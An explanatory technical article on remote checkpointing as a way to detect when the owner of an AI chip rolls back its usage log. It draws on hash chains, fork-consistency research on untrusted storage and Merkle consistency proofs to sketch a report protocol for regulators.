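# Detecting Rollback of AI Chip Logs by Remote Checkpointing

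## AI chip logs and why a chip can forget its own past

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs large neural networks. Several proposals for AI regulation and international treaties would have these chips log their own use for an outside party to check. The party that holds the chip (the Owner) may want to hide some of that use, and in many designs the Owner would also hold the storage that contains the log. The Owner could then erase this week's entries by restoring last week's copy of the storage. To detect this, remote checkpointing has the chip regularly send a short signed summary of its log to a regulator, vendor or treaty body (the Verifier). If the Owner restores an old log, the chip's later summaries will conflict with the ones it sent before.

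### What a chip would log

Such logs are still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already takes some of the raw measurements, with counters for floating-point operations (FLOPs, the unit of AI arithmetic), memory accesses, traffic between chips and power draw. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) the user can reset them.

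The simplest log entry would be a count of the computation a chip has done. Regulators could use this count because the EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs. Ansari found that the EU, US and UK approaches have all relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. Regulators could compare those figures with signed counts from the chips.

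An inspector cannot tell from a count what the computing was for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore proposed logging traces of the model itself. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) would pause the work, copy the neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and log a hash, or short fingerprint, of them. The moments have to be random because an Owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. An inspector could later ask the Owner for weights that match the hash and a record of the training run that produced them.

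A log could also hold workload certificates, which are signed records of the software and data that a job used. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes similar work at the company EQTY Lab. Keys built into the processors sign a record of the software first loaded on the machine, together with a session key. The session key then signs any code or data loaded later for training.

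The Verifier needs every log entry, whatever the entries contain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing were as claimed and checking that there were no undeclared uses. A log that has lost its last ten days can still be accurate about everything it contains. It would support the Owner's declarations, but the Verifier couldn't use it to find undeclared work from those ten days.

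### A four-entry log by hand

Chaining the entries with a hash function makes a log hard to edit. Each time the chip adds an entry, it hashes that entry together with the previous result. The new result is the log head, a short number that commits to every entry so far. The head after entry *n* is h(n) = H(h(n−1), e(n)), where H is the hash function and e(n) is the new entry.

Real hash functions such as SHA-256, which has a 256-bit output, are impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy one. It multiplies the previous head by 17, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. Each entry is the number of hours the chip computed that day, and the head starts at 100.

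| Day | Hours logged | Working | Log head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 × 100 + 20 = 1,720 | 720 |
| 2 | 5 | 17 × 720 + 5 = 12,245 | 245 |
| 3 | 24 | 17 × 245 + 24 = 4,189 | 189 |
| 4 | 11 | 17 × 189 + 11 = 3,224 | 224 |

Suppose that the Verifier has the head 224, and the Owner hands over a log in which day 3 reads 4 hours instead of 24. The Verifier redoes the sums. Day 3 now gives 169, day 4 gives 884, and 884 is not 224, so someone has changed the log. (The toy function is weak. The Owner could rescue the forgery by entering 351 hours for day 4, which brings the head back to 224. Cryptographers design functions like SHA-256 so that finding such a compensating entry is infeasible.)

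Now suppose the Verifier has no head yet, and the Owner deletes days 3 and 4. The remaining log has two entries and the head 245. The sums are still correct because 245 was the head at the end of day 2. Each head depends only on the entries up to that point, so a log with its latest entries deleted looks exactly like the log before they were added. Only a later head, stored where the Owner can't reach it, would reveal the deletion.

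### Signing key, secure boot and attestation

Anyone can compute a hash, so the Verifier needs a way to confirm that a given log head came from a given chip. The chip therefore has a private signing key, and anyone with the matching public key can check its signatures. In the design from *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the chip generates both keys itself, ideally inside a dedicated security module, and shares the public key before it takes any measurements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a sealed enclosure that wipes the private key if anyone tampers with it. A signature does not expire on its own, so if the chip signed the head 245 on day 2, that signature is still valid a year later.

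Secure boot allows the chip to start only firmware cryptographically signed by the manufacturer. Many devices also have rollback protection for firmware, in which the chip compares the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and rejects versions that are too old. This prevents the Owner from going back to old firmware, but not from restoring an old log.

Remote attestation lets a distant Verifier check a chip's firmware. The chip hashes the firmware it has loaded and signs the result, and the Verifier compares it with the approved version. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features these checks require. But firmware attestation checks only the code, so a chip with the right firmware would pass even if its log were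 ten days out of date.

### Why the log ends up with the Owner

The problem would disappear if the chip could keep its latest log head in rewritable memory that survives a loss of power and that the Owner cannot access. Many accelerators probably have no such memory to spare, mostly because of how factories make them.

A chip's working memory is erased when the power goes off. Flash memory keeps its contents, but the standard kind, floating-gate flash, is difficult to build into an advanced chip. According to *Overview of Embedded Nonvolatile Memories for Automotive and IoT Applications*, an IEEE CAS talk abstract, its structure limits scaling beyond the 28-nanometre manufacturing generation. AI accelerators are made in generations below 7 nanometres, as Petrie (2025) notes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Another type of flash, called SONOS, might go further, though the talk's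 evidence consists of simulations and data from older chip structures. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes planning for the same difficulty when preparing OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, for manufacture. The target process might offer no flash block and no electrically programmable fuses, and the designers replaced the fuses with a memory that can't be changed after production.

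Advanced chips can instead use antifuses, which are tiny links that a chip can write once and never erase. Petrie estimates that 2,000 antifuses could record the use of one licence a day for five years. That is far too few to store log heads, since a new 256-bit head every day for five years would use about 467,000 antifuses, and a new head every hour would use about 11 million. Writing antifuses also requires a high voltage from outside the security circuit, and Petrie concedes that an attacker may be able to disable that supply.

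At least some accelerators appear to have protected memory. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 documents firmware rollback protection, and *Near-Term Enforcement* infers from this that the chip has some.

The full paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), reasons that such protection needs secure memory for the minimum version number, so the H100 must have some. The public documents don't make clear how much of it is free for other records. Even if flash is available, saving to it is slow, and frequent saving wears it out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests saving counters only once an hour, with a capacitor to power one last save when the electricity fails. An Owner who can choose when the power fails will look for ways to spoil that last save.

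So the designer turns to storage outside the chip, either a flash chip on the same circuit board or the host computer's disk, and both belong to the Owner. *SoK*, a study of attacks on circuit boards (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), estimates that the features on a board are a hundred to a million times the size of those inside a chip. An attacker can work on a board with a soldering iron, while changing a chip takes a focused ion beam and extensive reverse engineering. Signatures protect data on the board against alteration, but they don't prevent someone from replacing the log with an old copy, because the old copy's signature is genuine. Protection against old copies has to be inside the chip, as it was in Microsoft's Xbox 360, which stored its firmware in a flash chip on the board but had the fuses that prevented a return to older firmware inside the processor.

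A chip that forgets its log helps the Owner, but forgetting other data can help the regulator. In the off-switch that Petrie designed, each security circuit holds an allowance of permitted computing, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. An Owner who cuts the power loses the allowance and has to ask for a new licence.

### Rollback and the Owner's powers

Rollback means restoring an earlier, validly signed state of the log so that later entries disappear. In the toy example, the Owner copies the storage at the end of day 2, runs a forbidden job on days 3 and 4, switches the chip off and restores the copy. When the chip restarts, it finds its own valid signature on the head 245 and adds the hours of day 5 to a log that has no days 3 and 4. The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase. However, *CRISP* (2024), a paper on protecting cloud storage, reports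 that several of the counters in common security hardware are slow or wear out early.

The analysis of remote checkpointing assumes a threat model, a list of what the attacker can and cannot do. The chip runs the approved firmware, which logs everything it should, and the private key stays secret. The Owner controls everything else, and can cut the power at any instant, copy, replace or delete anything outside the chip, and delay or drop any network message. The Owner also wants to avoid discovery. Shavit borrows the term "covert adversary" for a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant.

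The assumptions about the firmware and the key are the doubtful ones, because most hardware security protects users from outsiders, and here the user is the suspect. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which a precisely timed voltage glitch during secure boot makes an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these security features are not typically designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Shavit accepts that unlimited physical access can defeat attestation, so the 2023 proposal includes physically inspecting a sample of chips for signs of tampering.

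Rollback is still worth studying separately. Glitching a chip or extracting its key takes skill and equipment and may leave marks for an inspector to find, while rollback only requires a copy of a disk. If rollback works, the Owner does not need the harder attacks, and hardening the chip against them will not help.

### Two places to keep a hash

The idea of sending log data off the chip goes back to Shavit's proposal. When the chip takes a snapshot of the weights, the large copy goes through the host computer to the Owner's storage. Only the hash must be stored securely, and Shavit proposes two ways to do this. The firmware can store it on the chip, in nonvolatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) that only the firmware can write to. This suits data centres with no outside connection. Otherwise, the chip signs the hash and sends it to a central server that the Verifier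 trusts. The chip can resume work only after the server returns a receipt.

The second option is strong because once the receipt arrives, the hash is out of the Owner's reach, and restoring old storage cannot remove it. The drawback is that computing depends on the connection. This hardly matters for a single chip, since Shavit's worked examples assume one snapshot every ten days on average. But a cluster of 10,000 such chips would take about 1,000 snapshots a day, or one every minute and a half. The chips in a large training run work in step, and Shavit notes that the rest may have to wait while one is frozen. A network outage of a few minutes could therefore halt the whole run.

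Remote checkpointing removes the wait. The chip keeps computing and adding to the log in the Owner's storage, and at intervals it sends the Verifier a checkpoint, which here means a log head signed by the chip. (In machine learning the word usually means a saved copy of a model's weights.) The Owner can still roll the log back, but the Verifier can use an earlier checkpoint to detect this. In the example, suppose the chip had sent the head 224 on the evening of day 4, before the Owner restored the copy from day 2. On day 5 the chip computes for 8 hours and adds this to the restored log. Since 17 × 245 + 8 = 4,173, the new head is 173. When the chip reports 173, the Verifier asks for the entries behind it and receives 20, 5 and 8. Those entries produce the heads 720, 245 and 173, but not 224, which the same chip signed the day before.

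## What a fork is and what fork consistency guarantees

The heads 224 and 173 cannot both come from one continuous log. Computer scientists call this a fork, and they worked out much of the theory in the 2000s for sharing files through a server that nobody trusts. The theory applies fairly well to AI chips, with one large exception. The theory relies on whoever requests work to remember that work, and on an AI chip that party is the Owner.

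### Rollback, truncation, fork and equivocation

These four are easy to confuse because one old copy of a log can be used for all of them. The example log, with entries of 20, 5, 24 and 11 hours and heads of 720, 245, 189 and 224, shows how they differ.

A rollback, such as restoring the storage from day 2, changes the chip's own state. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) defines a rollback attack as one that makes reads from a disk reflect only a prefix of the earlier operations, meaning the first few with none missing. A program that is still running can catch this by comparing the disk with hashes in its memory. Crashing the machine wipes those hashes, and the restarted program cannot tell the attack from an ordinary crash, so an Owner who controls the power will crash the chip before rolling back its storage.

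Truncation shortens the copy of the log that someone else sees, without changing the chip. On day 4, the Owner gives an inspector the first two entries and the chip's genuine signature on 245, while the chip continues from 224. There is only one history, and the inspector has an old part of it. When the inspector later gets an up-to-date head and the entries behind it, they include the missing days and don't conflict with the entries the inspector already had.

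Li (2006), in *Building Trustworthy Storage Services out of Untrusted Infrastructure*, calls two histories forked if neither is a prefix of the other. The logs 20, 5, 24, 11 and 20, 5, 8 are forked, while 20, 5 and 20, 5, 24, 11 are not. A rollback therefore creates a fork only when the restored chip logs an entry that differs from the original entry at the same position. If the chip computed for 24 hours and then 11 again, the toy heads would return to 189 and 224, and the two histories would look identical. Real log entries therefore need a part that never repeats, such as a fresh random number.

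Equivocation means giving incompatible statements to different recipients. For example, the Owner passes the signed head 224 to a regulator and the signed head 173 to the chip's vendor. In Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, this is called a split view. The signer can be honest. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on groups of servers that vote on a shared result, gives the example of a server that votes, loses its memory of the vote in a rollback, and votes again.

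### Signing the whole history

*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) described a file system for groups that cannot fully trust the server storing their files, such as programmers who share source code through a hosting company. The year before, attackers had broken into the main servers of Debian, a version of Linux, and its administrators froze development for several days while they checked for damage by hand. Signing each file separately would not have been enough to protect such a group, because the signature on an old version of a file stays valid, as does the signature on an old log head.

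Before the practical system, the SUNDR paper sets out a deliberately simple one. The server stores a list of every operation that anyone has ever performed, including reads. Each user signs the new operation together with the entire list before it. To read or change a file, the user's software (the client) does the following:

1. It locks the file system and downloads the whole list.
2. It checks the signatures, and checks that its own last operation is in the list.
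3. It replays the list to reconstruct the current files.
4. It adds the new operation, signs the longer list, uploads it and releases the lock.

The client has to remember its own last operation between visits. The security of the scheme depends on this small piece of memory.

MIT's *6.5840 2026 Lecture 19* (2026), teaching notes on SUNDR, describes an attack. User X uploads a program, A fixes a security hole in it, and B posts a news item announcing the fix. Whoever controls the server hides A's and B's entries from a fourth user, C. So C reads the unfixed program and signs a list containing only X's upload and C's own read.

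Suppose the attacker later wants C to see B's news item. The attacker can't send C the real list, because C's client will notice that C's read is missing. Inserting the news item before C's read fails too, because C signed a list without that item. If the attacker inserts it after C's read, B's signature won't match, because B signed a list that included A's fix but not C's read. The attacker can't sign for either user, so C can never see the news item or anything B does afterwards, since B's later signatures will all cover the news item. To avoid detection, the attacker must keep B and C on separate file systems forever.

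The example also shows why the list includes reads. If C had read the program without signing anything, the attacker could have sent C the full list the next day, and C would have had no record that conflicted with it.

Fork consistency means that once two users have seen different histories, neither can see the other's later operations without noticing that their histories differ. Li and colleagues call it the strongest notion of integrity possible without a trusted party online. It still leaves one attack undetectable. User A logs in, changes a file and leaves. User B arrives later, not knowing whether A was ever there, and the attacker discards A's change.

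### The tree of histories

David Mazières and Dennis Shasha had introduced fork consistency in 2002. The formal definition in Mazières, Li and Shasha, in *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage*, a talk on that work, uses a tree. ("Byzantine" is the technical term for a component that may misbehave in any way at all.) Take all the completed operations and arrange them in groups, with each group a node of the tree. The arrangement is a forking tree if it meets five conditions:

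1. Within a group, every read returns exactly the changes that came before it.
2. For each client, at least one group contains all of that client's operations.
3. Each operation appears in one highest node and in every node below it.
4. If one operation comes before another in some group, it does so in every group that contains both.
5. A group keeps its parent's operations and adds new ones only after them.

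A file system is fork consistent if such a tree exists at every moment, whatever the server does. The third condition prevents histories from rejoining. An operation that appears on two branches must also appear at a node above both, so it predates the split. In the chip example, entries 20 and 5 form the trunk, 24 and 11 are on one branch, and 8 is on the other.

Downloading the full history for every operation is impractical, so the real SUNDR uses version numbers instead. Each user signs a hash of their own files and a list of the latest version they have seen from every user. Suppose users *u* and *v* are both at version 1. User *u* makes a change and signs the list (2, 1). The attacker hides this from *v*, who makes a change and signs (1, 2). Without a fork, each new list would be at least as large as the previous one in every position. But (2, 1) is larger in the first position and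 (1, 2) is larger in the second, so neither can have come before the other. Anyone who sees both lists therefore knows there was a fork.

For a single chip, this list would shrink to one number, which cannot reveal a fork. The logs 20, 5, 24 and 20, 5, 8 both have three entries, but their heads, 189 and 173, differ. If the chip reported only a count of its entries, or even a genuine total that the Owner could bring back to the expected value, the Verifier could not tell the two histories apart.

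### The time-stamp box

Fork consistency by itself doesn't limit how long a fork can go unnoticed. Two users who rarely look at each other's work could stay on separate branches for months. The SUNDR paper's remedy is a "time stamp box", a trusted machine with permission to write a single file, which it updates through SUNDR every 5 seconds.

Suppose the attacker separates A from B. The box's next update joins one of the two histories, say A's, and the box's signature covers A's recent work. The attacker can't show that update to B without revealing the fork, so B sees the file stop changing. Users who keep seeing the updates know that any split between them happened within the last 5 seconds. In the talk by Mazières and colleagues, the box writes only once a day. This needs less traffic, but a fork can last a day before anyone has reason to suspect it.

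SUNDR also considers using a trusted machine to run the program that puts operations in order, which would rule out forks altogether. But every operation would then depend on that machine, much as Shavit's chips would wait for receipts from a central server, and a trusted machine may have a worse connection than an untrusted one. By contrast, operations don't wait for the box, so if it fails, users lose the assurance it provides but can still reach their files.

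Periodic checkpoints derive directly from the box. The box is a trusted outside party that writes into the log, whereas a checkpoint sends the log head to a trusted outside party, the Verifier. Both require choosing an interval, and in both a missing message is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because ordinary network failures can also cause it.

### Why clients who never communicate cannot detect a fork

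Later work generalised fork consistency from file systems to other shared services, under the name fork-linearizability. A service is linearizable if its operations appear to happen one at a time, in an order that respects real time, so that an operation which finished before another began also comes first in the order. Cachin, shelat and Shraer, in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*, define the forked version through the view of each client *i*, which is an ordered list πᵢ of operations:

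- πᵢ contains every operation that client *i* completed.
- πᵢ respects real time.
- The results in πᵢ are those that a correct service would give if it ran the operations in that order.
- If an operation *o* is in both πᵢ and πⱼ, the operations before *o* are identical in the two lists.

The last condition again prevents rejoining. If all the clients have the same list, the service is linearizable in the ordinary sense.

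No protocol can guarantee more than fork consistency if the clients have no contact with one another. Suppose client 1 writes a value, and the server then restores its memory to the moment before the write. When client 2 then reads, it receives exactly the messages an honest server would have sent if client 1 had never written anything. Any check client 2 runs must give the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or flags honest servers too. Client 1 also received a normal confirmation, so the attack can be detected only by comparing the two clients' records.

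The same paper proves that any protocol that provides fork-linearizability must sometimes make a reader wait for another client to finish writing, even when the server is honest. The Verifier of a chip log can avoid this wait because it can work with a head that is a few minutes old.

*Fail-Aware Untrusted Storage* (Cachin, Keidar and Shraer, 2011) avoids the wait in another way. In its system, FAUST, an operation can finish before it becomes "stable". An operation is stable with respect to another client once the two clients are certain to share the same history up to that point. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob work in Europe while Carlos is asleep in America. Alice has just finished her operation 10 and receives the notice [10, 8, 3]. The notice means that she and Bob agree up to her operation 8, and she and Carlos up to her operation 3. She can't yet tell whether Carlos is offline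 or the server is hiding his work.

FAUST settles the question by having Alice's client contact Carlos's client directly. If her client receives nothing new from him for a set time, it asks his client for its latest version by a route that avoids the server, such as email. If the two versions don't fit into one order, her client warns everybody. Provided these direct messages eventually arrive, every operation either becomes stable or leads to a warning, and an honest server never triggers a warning. If the server also signs its replies, conflicting replies are lasting evidence that it cannot disown.

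Remote checkpointing has a close counterpart to stability. Once the Verifier returns a signed receipt for a head, that head is the chip's acknowledged head, and every entry up to it is stable with respect to the Verifier.

### LCM: clients that remember for a processor

SUNDR and FAUST assume that no part of the server can be trusted. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) studies a setting much closer to an AI chip. Its system, LCM, uses a trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX. This is a protected area of a processor that runs approved code and keeps its memory out of reach of the rest of the machine. The code inside can be trusted, but its protected memory is lost when it stops, so it has to save its state, encrypted, on a disk that the server's operator controls. The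 operator can stop and restart the code at will, feed it an old state, and drop or delay its messages.

The operator can also start several copies of the same program and send different clients to different copies, which creates a fork even if nobody restores an old state. In *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026) examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to such cloning, including 3 that used monotonic counters to stop rollback. An AI chip with a single logging circuit would be less exposed because, as Brandenburger and colleagues point out, a fork on a single running copy always involves at least one rollback.

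*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how counter-based systems such as Memoir, ROTE, Ariadne and Nimble hash the whole state into one digest, combine it with the current counter value, and sign the result, so that an old state carries an old number. LCM dispenses with the counter and spreads the memory among the clients. Each client keeps the sequence number *t* of its last operation and the hash *h* of the history up to that operation. The protected program keeps a table with the same two values for every client. An operation then goes as follows:

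1. The client sends its request along with its stored *t* and *h*.
2. The program compares them with its table, and halts if they differ.
3. Otherwise it adds one to the sequence number, carries out the request, and computes a new hash from the old hash, the request, the new number and the client's identity.
4. It updates the table, encrypts its entire state and passes it to the server to store.
5. It replies with the result, the new *t* and *h*, and the number of the latest operation that is stable among a majority of clients. It also returns the client's old hash, so that the client can match the reply to its request.

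Suppose Alice performs operation 1, Bob performs operation 2 and Alice performs operation 3, and the operator then restores the state saved after operation 2. If Alice calls next, she sends 3 as the number of her last operation, but the program's table lists 1 for her, so the program halts. If Bob calls first, his values match, and the program carries out his request as a second "operation 3", which creates a fork. The fork stays hidden until Alice calls the copy Bob is using, so the operator has to keep her on a separate copy permanently to avoid detection. If only a minority of the clients are on her copy, none of her new operations will become stable among a majority, and she can see that the number of the latest stable operation in her replies has stopped rising.

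LCM slows a program modestly. Brandenburger and colleagues tested it on a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name, running on a desktop PC with up to 32 clients and an even mix of reads and writes. When requests were processed in batches of up to 16, the store with LCM handled 0.72 to 0.98 times as many operations per second as the same SGX store without it. Without batching, the range was 0.67 to 0.95. LCM adds 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply, so the slowdown is smaller for larger values. With eight clients, throughput fell by about 20% for 100-byte values and 11% for 2,500-byte values.

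A version with a hardware counter ran about 12 operations per second, and LCM with batching was 96 to 2,063 times faster. Intel's Linux software did not support hardware counters at the time, so the program simulated one by pausing for 60 milliseconds per operation, the delay measured for a real counter on Windows. A counter is slower but exposes a rollback immediately, whereas LCM detects one only when the right client calls.

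These figures come from runs in which the server did not wait for each write to reach the disk. When it did wait, as a system must to survive crashes, LCM with batching ran at 0.71 to 0.75 times the speed of the batched store without LCM. The overhead on a chip would be different, because the chip would contact the Verifier once per checkpoint rather than for every log entry.

### From file servers to AI chips

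LCM's trusted program resembles the chip, and its server resembles the Owner. The table compares the roles in full.

| Role | SUNDR | LCM | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the storage and may lie | File server | Cloud server | Owner |
| Asks for the work | Users | Clients | Owner |
| Vouches for the history | Users | Trusted program | Chip |
| Remembers the latest head | Users | Clients | Verifier, for reported heads only |

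The problem is in the second row. In SUNDR and LCM, honest parties request every operation and remember what they requested. On an AI chip, the Owner requests the work and may want no record of it, and the Verifier learns of it only through checkpoints.

A restored chip cannot meet the second condition of the forking tree, that some branch contains everything a given client has done, because it has signed entries on both branches and neither branch holds them all. A SUNDR user would have noticed that their own last operation was missing from the second branch and refused to sign it. The chip has no memory of its last operation, so it signs whatever follows from the state it loads.

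The rule against rejoining holds for every fork in SUNDR, but on a chip it holds only once both branches have reached a Verifier. Suppose the Verifier has acknowledged 224. If the chip then reports 173, no later restoring of storage can remove the conflict. But suppose the Owner copies the storage at 224, runs the chip for 8 more hours (17 × 224 + 8 = 3,816, so the head is 816), restores the copy, runs the chip for 3 hours and reports the new head, 811. The log has forked into 816 and 811, but the Verifier sees a log that correctly extends 224, and no honest party has a record of 816.

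Fork consistency still holds between several Verifiers, because Verifiers remember what they have received. If a regulator holds 224 and a vendor holds 173, any later head from the vendor's branch commits to a history that excludes 224, so the Owner can't show it to the regulator without exposing the fork. But as with Alice and Carlos, the regulator and the vendor could stay on separate branches indefinitely unless they compare what they have received.

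Two conflicting signed heads would convince an outsider as well as the Verifier, because only the chip can sign with its private key. LCM's evidence is weaker in this respect because its clients share a secret key with the trusted program, so Alice could have written any message that she presents as proof. The conflicting heads would show that the chip had returned to an earlier state, but not that anyone intended it. A badly timed power cut can also make a chip restart from an old entry, so FAUST's guarantee never to accuse an honest party does not apply here.

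Remote checkpoints also give a weaker guarantee about when rollback is detected. Chu and colleagues count a program as detecting rollback only if it never runs on out-of-date data, so a rollback can only cause a loss of service. A chip with remote checkpoints runs on the old log until its next report. Detection this late would be useless for a program that limits password guesses, because the attacker would already have the password. But a regulator looking for hidden computing can still use late evidence, even though the computing is over.

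LCM's halting check could narrow this gap. At start-up, the Verifier would send the chip the last acknowledged head, and the chip would halt if its restored log did not contain that head. The Owner can block this message, so the chip would also need a limit on how long it may run without receiving one.

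## How a chip reports its log and how a restored state is exposed

Engineers could assemble a checkpoint protocol from published parts. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) provides a draft message format for organisations that keep their records private and publish only signed summaries. Certificate Transparency supplies a short proof that a log has only been appended to. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) uses random numbers and signed receipts to protect cloud programs against rollback. *PeerReview* (2007) uses signed log heads as evidence against misbehaving computers in a network. The combination is only a sketch, and a chip would need new firmware to run it.

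### What a checkpoint contains

One possible layout takes 200 bytes:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | 8 | Tells the Verifier which public key and which earlier reports to use |
| Entry count | 8 | Gives the length of the log |
| Log head | 32 | Commits to every entry so far |
| Previous acknowledged head, with its entry count | 40 | Links this report to the last one the Verifier accepted |
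| Verifier's random number | 16 | Shows that the chip signed the report recently |
| Firmware measurement | 32 | Identifies the code that wrote the log |
| Signature | 64 | Ties all the other fields to one chip |

The hashes are SHA-256. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an Internet standards body, gives 64 bytes as the smallest signature size in current schemes.

The Verifier detects a rollback mainly through the previous acknowledged head. A restored chip may no longer have a record of which head the Verifier last accepted, so the Verifier sends it that head's entry count, but not the head itself. The chip then looks up the head at that count in its current log. If the log is intact, the result matches the head that the Verifier accepted.

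Without the random number, the Owner could send in a report that the chip signed last week. The number also lets the Verifier date the report by its own clock, because the chip must have signed after the Verifier chose the number and before the Verifier received the report. Mih's format includes the time of issue, but that would depend on the chip's clock, which the Owner might be able to tamper with.

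The firmware measurement is needed because a signature only shows who signed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a log can be well formed, correctly signed and false if someone has replaced the software that writes it.

Some of these fields already exist. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results of checking an attestation report from a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. The results include whether the random number matches, which driver and firmware versions the chip runs, and whether its measurements match the reference values. Nvidia's *nras introduction* describes an online service that checks such reports and issues signed results. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) would require accelerators that hold valuable model weights to sign their start-up measurements with hardware-protected keys. The fields about the log are missing. Even the existing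 parts may not be strong enough, since Ansari judges that attestation on AI chips still needs research before regulators could depend on it.

### From report to receipt

A single report goes as follows:

1. The Verifier sends the chip a fresh random number and the entry count of the last head it accepted.
2. The chip finds its own head at that count, fills in the fields, signs the checkpoint and sends it with a proof that the new log extends the old one.
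3. The Verifier checks the signature, the random number and the firmware measurement.
4. The Verifier compares the chip's earlier head with the one it accepted, and checks the proof.
5. The Verifier writes the checkpoint to permanent storage.
6. The Verifier signs a receipt for the new head, which becomes the chip's acknowledged head.

The Verifier has to store the checkpoint before it signs the receipt. If its server signed first and then crashed, the Verifier could lose its record of a head it had already acknowledged. Certificate Transparency logs sign first to avoid delays, issuing a signed promise to add the certificate later. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) criticises this because a browser that accepts the promise has to trust that the certificate will be added. An early promise is unnecessary for a chip that keeps computing while it waits for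 the receipt.

The receipt also protects the Owner, who can use it to show that a report arrived. But receipts get lost, and the published designs handle this differently. In Mih's format, each checkpoint identifies the one before it. If that is not the last one the recipient accepted, the recipient must refuse the new checkpoint and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. So if a checkpoint is lost in transit and the sender doesn't resend it, the next one makes an honest sender appear to have tampered with the log. In *tlog witness*, a specification for servers that countersign the heads of public logs, the server responds to a mismatched count with the count it last signed, and the sender can try again from there. An engineer on the Sigsum mailing list planned to rely on that reply whenever a server failed to answer in time. The *tlog witness* approach is better for chips, because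 networks drop messages and an honest chip can always prove that its log extends the older head. Step 1 builds this in by giving the chip the right count from the start.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, note that an auditor can safely discard a head after checking that a later one extends it. Mih recommends keeping all checkpoints. The Verifier needs only the newest head to catch later rollbacks, because it commits to everything before it. Older checkpoints are still useful because each one shows that certain entries existed by a certain day.

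### Checking that the new log extends the old one

Suppose the Verifier accepted a head at entry 100 and the chip now reports one at entry 160. If the log is a hash chain, the Verifier starts from the old head, adds the 60 new entries one at a time, and checks that the result matches the new head. *PeerReview* hashes the content of each entry before adding it to the chain, so a chip using that method could keep the contents private and send only their hashes. With 32-byte hashes, the proof for these 60 entries takes 1,920 bytes, and it grows with every new entry.

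A Merkle tree needs less. It hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes together in pairs, then pairs up the results, and so on until a single hash is left. This last hash, the root, serves as the log head. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* defines a consistency proof, a short list of hashes from inside the tree that links an old root to a new one. By its rules, the proof from entry 100 to entry 160 has seven hashes:

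| Entries covered by the hash | Needed for the head at entry 100 | Needed for the head at entry 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | Yes | Yes |
| 65–96 | Yes | Yes |
| 97–100 | Yes | Yes |
| 101–104 | No | Yes |
| 105–112 | No | Yes |
| 113–128 | No | Yes |
| 129–160 | No | Yes |

*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) describes the check in two steps. The Verifier combines the first three hashes and compares the result with the old head, then combines all seven and compares the result with the new head. Both steps use the same three hashes, so if both results match, both logs start with the same 100 entries. To cheat, the Owner would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

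The seven hashes take 224 bytes. The proof for a log of *n* entries has at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A chip that added an entry every second would have about 31.5 million entries after a year. Its proof would need at most 26 hashes, or 832 bytes, whether the last accepted head was an hour old or a month old. A hash chain would need 115,200 bytes if the head was an hour old.

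The gap is just as wide when looking up one old entry. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach found that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that it contains a given event, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes. These proofs need no signature of their own, because the check fails if the Owner alters a hash. The hashes can therefore come from the Owner's disk.

### A chip restored to entry 80

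Suppose the Verifier has accepted heads at entries 50 and 100. The Owner copied the chip's storage at entry 80. After the report at entry 100, the chip runs a hidden job and its log reaches entry 160. The Owner then cuts the power, restores the copy and restarts the chip, which adds new entries from 81 onwards. By the next report, the log has reached entry 130.

Call the original history A and the restored one B, so that A100 is the head at entry 100 in the original history. The Verifier sends a new random number and the count 100. It now has these two checkpoints:

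| Field | Report at entry 100 | Next report |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Chip 7 | Chip 7 |
| Entry count | 100 | 130 |
| Log head | A100 | B130 |
| Previous acknowledged head | A50, at entry 50 | B100, at entry 100 |
| Random number | First | Second |
| Firmware measurement | Approved version | Approved version |
| Signature | Valid | Valid |

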